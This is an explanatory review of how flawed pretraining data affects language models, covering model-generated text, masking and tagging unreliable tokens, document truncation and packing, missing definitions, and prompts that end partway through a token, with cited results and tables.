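Training on documents written entirely by models carries a different risk. Yuan and colleagues cite studies in which repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models narrowed the range of text they produced, unless the training data still included real data. The narrowing was worse when the models mostly chose their most likely tokens. In an earlier example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduced the word "large" from 20% of cases to 6%. A second model trained on this output and sampled at the same temperature would use "large" only 0.4% of the time.

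Mohri and colleagues used web pages from before 2023, which probably contain little text written by language models. They are unsure whether a growing share of such text will be harmful.

### Leaving wrong tokens out of the loss or marking them

If developers knew which tokens were wrong, they could leave them out of the loss, a method called loss masking. Yuan and colleagues tested it under ideal conditions, replacing tokens with plausible wrong ones and using a perfect list of their positions. They measured how much of the lost performance each remedy recovered, with 100% meaning a model as good as one trained on clean text.

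Masking recovered nothing for either model. Recovery was −13% for GPT-2, meaning the masked model was slightly worse than the one trained without any remedy, and −0.3% for SmolLM2. The models no longer learned to predict the wrong tokens but still received them as context, where plausible replacements do more harm. Masking also removed about a tenth of the targets.

The researchers then used the same list to mark the wrong tokens in the input. They added one learned vector to the internal representation of every reliable token and a different one to that of every unreliable token. The loss still included every token. A model predicts each token before reading it, so these "reliability flags" can affect only later predictions. The flags recovered 39% of the damage for GPT-2 and 41% for SmolLM2. As a control, flags at random positions recovered none.

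Masking can still help with other kinds of damage, such as the misspelled words in Kojima and colleagues' experiment. This fits the reversal, because misspellings produce improbable tokens, which do more harm as targets than plausible ones. Ye and colleagues didn't need masking when they added wrong steps to mathematics solutions, perhaps because a note after each wrong step flagged it.

No developer has a perfect list of the wrong tokens in a web corpus. A detector that looks for high-loss tokens would find random replacements much more easily than plausible ones, although both did similar harm in normal training. The 40% is therefore closer to an upper limit for this type of flag than to what developers could expect in practice.

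Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing where the damage is. They first trained models briefly on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random weights. These sequences look like noise but contain regular patterns. They then pretrained the models on web text with some sequences replaced by random tokens.

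With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model that first trained on patterned sequences needed 49% fewer tokens of web text to reach the loss of a model without this extra stage. The extra stage used only 65 million tokens. Purely random sequences gave almost no benefit, so the patterns must matter. During the noisy pretraining, the models that had the extra stage gradually learned to give less attention to earlier corrupted tokens when processing other corrupted tokens. The method also lowered the loss on the cleaner part of a web corpus, so part of the gain isn't specific to noise.

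### Filters and tags for whole passages

Developers usually deal with bad text by filtering out whole documents. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. With little training compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But the filters had also removed useful text, and models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version when trained for long enough.

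Filtering still makes sense at current training scales. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, models trained on unfiltered text would overtake those trained on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

Tags let developers keep doubtful text while giving the model a way to recognise it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, tested tags on artificial biographies. They measured how much information about the people, such as birthdays and employers, a model had stored. With enough repetition, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, but only about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared just 100 times in training.

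The researchers then added seven junk tokens for every useful one. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, but their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the loss. At 300 exposures, capacity was a third of what models trained without junk achieved at 100, and at 1,000 exposures it was about three-quarters.

This loss is much greater than the harm from random tokens in the experiments by Ru and colleagues. But the junk here was useless facts rather than garble, so it closely resembled the useful text. A model can't easily separate the facts worth storing from the useless ones, which take up some of the same limited space.

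Putting a special token before the useful text reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". The model learns during training that text with this tag contains facts that come up again, without being told that the tag means quality. The invented newspaper names in the experiment by Li and colleagues worked similarly, because the model could use them to learn which sources agreed with the rest of the text.

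A tag can also control what a model writes. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models the size of GPT-2 small on 3.3 billion tokens. In one test, an automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. The researchers put one tag before the acceptable sentences and another before the rest, and trained the model on all of them. To generate text, they prompted the model with the tag for acceptable sentences.

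The generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained without markers. A model trained with markers assigns toxic sentences most of their probability after the other marker, so it can predict the training text well without writing such sentences after the first. The marker supplies information about the source that the model would otherwise have to infer from the context.

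Korbak and colleagues also tested the method on private information and the layout of Python code, and compared it with four other ways of using the scores in pretraining. For toxicity, tagging gave the best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and preserving general ability. In the other two tests, no other method beat it on both counts, though filtering produced fewer violations of the layout rules. Adding the markers only in a later stage of training reduced toxicity much less than using them from the start.

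The accuracy of these tags depends on the classifier that assigns them. Toxic language and badly laid out code are relatively easy to detect automatically, but a false statement in a polished article might well be tagged as good text. A tag that names the website doesn't require a classifier, but it can't separate the true statements on a site from the false ones.

Researchers have used similar markers for other purposes. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2019 study that tagged machine-translated sentences in the training data of translation systems and a 2026 study that marked hazardous text for language models.

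## Truncated documents and prompts cut off partway

Cutting a document in two can mislead a model even when every word in both pieces is correct. The second piece may depend on something in the first, so a model trained on the second alone may have to predict words without the information that explains them. Users create a similar problem when they show a model one page of a contract or send a prompt that stops in the middle of a word.

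### How documents become training sequences

Models train on sequences of a fixed length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that over 95% of pretraining tokens come in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Documents range from a few words to whole books, and padding each short one to full length with blank tokens would waste a lot of computation. So developers usually join the documents into one stream, with an end-of-document token after each, and cut the sequences from that stream.

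*Screening Is Enough* (2026) gives an example with two documents, "a b c d" and "e f g h i", and a sequence length of 8. The input is "a b c d e f g h", the target after "d" is the end-of-document token, and the target after "h" is "i". More commonly, the end-of-document token is also part of the input, so the model has to predict "e" from it. The paper objects that "e" isn't a meaningful continuation of an unrelated document, although such targets do teach a model how documents tend to begin.

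A cut leaves no such token, so the model gets no signal that a sequence starts halfway through a document. Marking every cut as an ending would instead teach the model to stop mid-sentence. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes this effect in translation. One training example pairs a German phrase meaning "And the lyrics continue:" with the single English word "And". Enough examples like this can teach a model that a translation might end after one word.

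### What a cut teaches

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Python program that loads its settings into a variable called "config" and uses "config" a few lines later. If the program is cut between those lines, the second sequence uses "config" without defining it, so the model trains on faulty code even though the original program was correct. From many such sequences, the model learns that programs sometimes use names without defining them.

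This happens less often when sequences are longer. If a program uses a name 500 tokens after defining it, cuts every 2,048 tokens will separate the two about 24% of the time (500/2,048). Cuts every 8,192 tokens will separate them about 6% of the time.

An ideal predictor would learn that a sequence with no end-of-document token in front of it may be the later part of a longer document, so any names it leaves undefined may have been defined earlier. If a user's prompt also lacks that token, the model can't be sure that nothing is missing.

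Ding and colleagues use a simplified process to show a less obvious harm. The first digit of a sequence is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later digit equals the first with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite value, so the first digit works like a definition. Model A trains on whole sequences and model B on sequences without their first digit, both with unlimited data.

When both models get a whole sequence that starts with 1, with p = 0.9, model A assigns a 90% probability to the next digit being 1. Model B treats the first digit as one more unreliable copy of an unseen digit. Two copies agree if both are right or both are wrong, so model B's probability is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Its expected loss on the second digit is 0.350 nats, compared with 0.325 for model A. The gap shrinks as more digits arrive. Model B was never trained on sequences with the definition in its proper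 place, so it gives the definition too little weight even when it is there.

### Packing documents without cutting them

Best-fit packing, which Ding and colleagues proposed, avoids most cuts. It splits only documents longer than a sequence. It then sorts all the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, starting a new sequence when none does.

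Their example has five documents, here called A to E, with 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and a limit of 8 tokens per sequence.

| Method | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 | Sequence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining and cutting | 8 of A | 6 of A, 2 of B | 5 of B, 3 of C | 2 of C, all of D and E |
| Best-fit packing | 8 of A | all of B | 6 of A, all of D | all of C and E |

Joining and cutting splits A, B and C, while packing splits only A, which is too long for any sequence, and still needs just four sequences. For a web collection of about a billion documents, packing took only three hours on a single processor thread and produced just 0.0024% more sequences than joining and cutting.

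To measure the benefit, the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in data preparation. In two pairs, each model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, with sequences of 2,048 tokens for one pair and 8,192 for the other. In a third pair, each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of code, in sequences of 2,048.

| Test | Cut, 2,048 | Packed, 2,048 | Cut, 8,192 | Packed, 8,192 |
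|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, average of eight scores | 46.7% | 48.9% | 47.1% | 49.0% |
| Answering from a passage with altered facts | 45.6% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| Following instructions that conflict with a memorised text | 35.6% | 41.6% | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Programs with an undefined name, HumanEval | 5.1% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Programs with an undefined name, MBPP | 9.5% | 4.0% | – | – |

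HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems. The drop in undefined names is the most direct evidence, because training on cut documents should lead a model to make this mistake, and software can detect it reliably. The code model also solved slightly more HumanEval problems on the first attempt (18.3% compared with 17.5%).

Packing helped most in the two tests where the model had to follow the context even though it conflicted with what the model had memorized, as the simplified process would suggest. Those gains were about half as large with the longer sequences, which contain fewer cuts. Packing hardly affected general knowledge, perhaps because a common fact lost to a cut in one document still appears in many others. These results concern faithfulness to a supplied text, whereas the bounds of Kalai and Vempala concern facts that a model never learned.

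### What recent training runs do

Developers now mostly keep documents whole in the later stages of training, but they disagree about whether to do so in pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites Ding and colleagues for its decision to pack documents in pretraining, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes best-fit packing into sequences of 8,192 tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers Reflection's first open model, describes joining documents in pretraining and cutting them into sequences of about 16,000 tokens, with an end-of-document token only where a document really ends.

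*GLM-4.5* (2025) leaves best-fit packing out of pretraining because its developers consider random truncation a good form of data augmentation, a way to get more varied training examples from the same material. They don't support this with a comparison, but it is plausible, because users often paste in text without its beginning and a model may benefit from practice on such text. That benefit would have to outweigh the harm from training on names whose definitions have been cut off.

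GLM-4.5's developers switched to best-fit packing for mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses more specialised material, to avoid cutting through a chain of reasoning or a collection of related code files. Beam's developers also kept documents whole at that stage, but discarded any that were too long for a sequence. *K2-V2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe packing whole conversations when training models to answer users. K2-V2's sequences of 65,536 tokens each contained fewer than three tokens of padding.

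Packing still puts unrelated documents side by side, but developers can add an attention mask that stops the model from using one document to predict the next. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes packing without such a mask, and DeepSeek-V4 added one. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, the developers of Llama 3 found that masks had little effect in standard pretraining but mattered for very long sequences.

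None of this can restore text that went missing before the developers received it. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that this limit had truncated 23% of the documents in a large collection of PDFs. These were long documents, so they accounted for 63% of the collection's text. The current limit of five mebibytes would still truncate 5.9% of the documents, which account for 30% of the text. Some web pages are also incomplete at the source, for example because of a paywall. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens, labels cut-off text so developers can filter it out.

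### Whether base models recognise a cut

There seems to be no published test of whether base models recognise that a document has been cut off. A missing end is normal for them, since every prediction in training continues an unfinished text. A missing beginning or middle should matter more, because the remaining text may depend on what was removed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers gave OPT and Pythia models parts of a series of documents from their training data. Given half of the first document, the models finished it and went on to the second. Given the first and third, they continued with the fourth and never returned to the missing second. The models could evidently continue a text from almost any point, but the results don't show whether they detected the missing document.

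Base models respond to whether a text looks finished. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), one prompt described a student's problem and asked for a creative solution. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B added another question about the problem, and the base version of Gemma-3-12B added a note on how answers would be graded, as if the prompt were an unfinished exam question. When a programming prompt ended with the symbols that close a block of code, base models often wrote nothing. The researchers think the models took these symbols for the end of the document.

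Language models are often poor at finding gaps, even when asked directly. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested them on poems, number sequences and code changes with parts removed, and gave them the original for comparison. The models it tested are now old, and finding a gap on request is a different task from allowing for one while predicting the next token. A more direct test would give a base model the second half of a program, with and without an end-of-document token in front. If the model can distinguish a fragment from a complete file, its continuation should use more names that the visible code doesn't define when the token is absent.

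### Passages without their definitions

Chat models face the same problem when a user or a search system shows them only part of a document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether this clause covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly when it saw only the clause and correctly when it also saw the definition. The capital letter in "Trademarks" suggests that the contract defines the term, but a model can't work out the definition from the clause alone.

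To study such errors under controlled conditions, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions about common words with a new meaning, 25% of those about invented words and 15% of those about words with their usual meaning. The figures for GPT-6-astra were 37%, 13% and 4%. Both models made more errors on common words with a new meaning than on invented words, presumably because they relied on the common words' usual meanings.

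The errors also often persisted across repeated sampling. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly with greedy decoding. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1. All ten repeated the same wrong answer on 93 of the 229 questions, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142.

The model's confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong. Wu and Xiao measured how often a wrong answer showed more signs of doubt than a correct one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For common words with a new meaning, the figure was 56% when they measured doubt by disagreement among the ten samples and 46% when they used the model's stated confidence.

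Supplying the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own definition without seeing the source, accuracy was 71%, because its definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The missing information has to come from the document, but in tests on real contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages returned by a search contained the relevant definition.

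In the real contracts, supplying the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some of the rest may be mistakes in the answer key, which a language model drafted. When two other models checked 20 questions from each set, both accepted the key for 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions. The study also can't show that truncated training data caused the errors, since a person who saw only that clause might well make the same mistake.

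### Prompts that stop inside a token

A prompt can also stop in the middle of a token, which causes errors even when the prompt contains enough information to predict the rest. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Hello wor". A person would expect "ld" next, but OLMo2-1B gives it a probability of about 0.05%. If the prompt is just "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 3%, which is about 60 times as high.

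The cause is that " world", with its leading space, is a single token. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, never produces " wor" followed by "ld", so that pair never appears in the model's training data. The model therefore treats " wor" as evidence that the word is not "world". Researchers call this the partial token problem, the prompt boundary problem or tokenization bias.

*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) shows that even a perfect predictor of tokens can mispredict what follows a prompt that ends partway through a token. Suppose a text contains only the letters A and B, and the tokens are "AA", "A" and "B". The tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, so the token "A" can occur only before a "B". Given the prompt "A", a perfect model therefore predicts "B" with certainty, however often A follows A in the text.

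English speakers can usually avoid the problem by ending prompts with a complete word and no space. This doesn't work everywhere, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are you going to finish that?* In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. Punctuation causes the same problem in code. In Python, the "():" at the end of a function's first line can be one token, so a prompt that stops after "()" stops inside it.

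Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and began the repetition for them, stopping partway through a token. For comparison, they also ended the prompt at the previous token boundary. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly, including with two remedies.

| Text | Ends at a token boundary | Ends inside a token | Inside, with token healing | Inside, with exact method |
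|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 94% | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| German | 89% | 16% | 83% | 100% |
| Code | 88% | 5% | 94% | 100% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, so they assign a lower probability to the right continuation.

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and restricts the model's next token to those that match the removed text. For "Hello wor", it removes " wor" and allows only continuations that begin with " wor". This is a heuristic, because the right token may start earlier than the prompt's last token.

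An exact method has to find the probability of a continuation given the prompt's characters, regardless of how the tokenizer splits them:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + continuation) / P(text starts with prompt)

Hayase and colleagues compute this with ByteSampler. It lists every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce and that covers the prompt, with only the last token allowed to extend past the prompt's end. It then picks a sequence in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, and generation continues as usual. If the tokens that can complete "Hello wor" had a total probability of 4% after "Hello" (an invented figure), ByteSampler would choose " world", which has a probability of 3%, 75% of the time.

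*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes an earlier exact method that considers far more token sequences than ByteSampler. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens for a typical 100-character prompt, compared with 24 for ByteSampler and 23.5 with no correction for the cut-off. ByteSampler needs so few because it discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, and the remaining sequences differ only in how they split the last few characters of the prompt.

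When English documents were cut off at random characters, OLMo2-1B predicted the next character correctly 29% of the time with no remedy, 72% with token healing and 82% with ByteSampler. Neither remedy involved retraining, so the model had already learned what it needed to continue the text.

Developers can also prepare models for such prompts in training. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens that combine punctuation with line breaks, and DeepSeek-V4's developers kept this practice. Xu and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-V3 report doesn't test how much it helps. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) describes another method, which cuts documents into three parts at random characters before tokenizing them. It then moves the middle part to the end and marks the parts with special tokens, so the model learns to fill a gap whose edges may fall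 inside a word.
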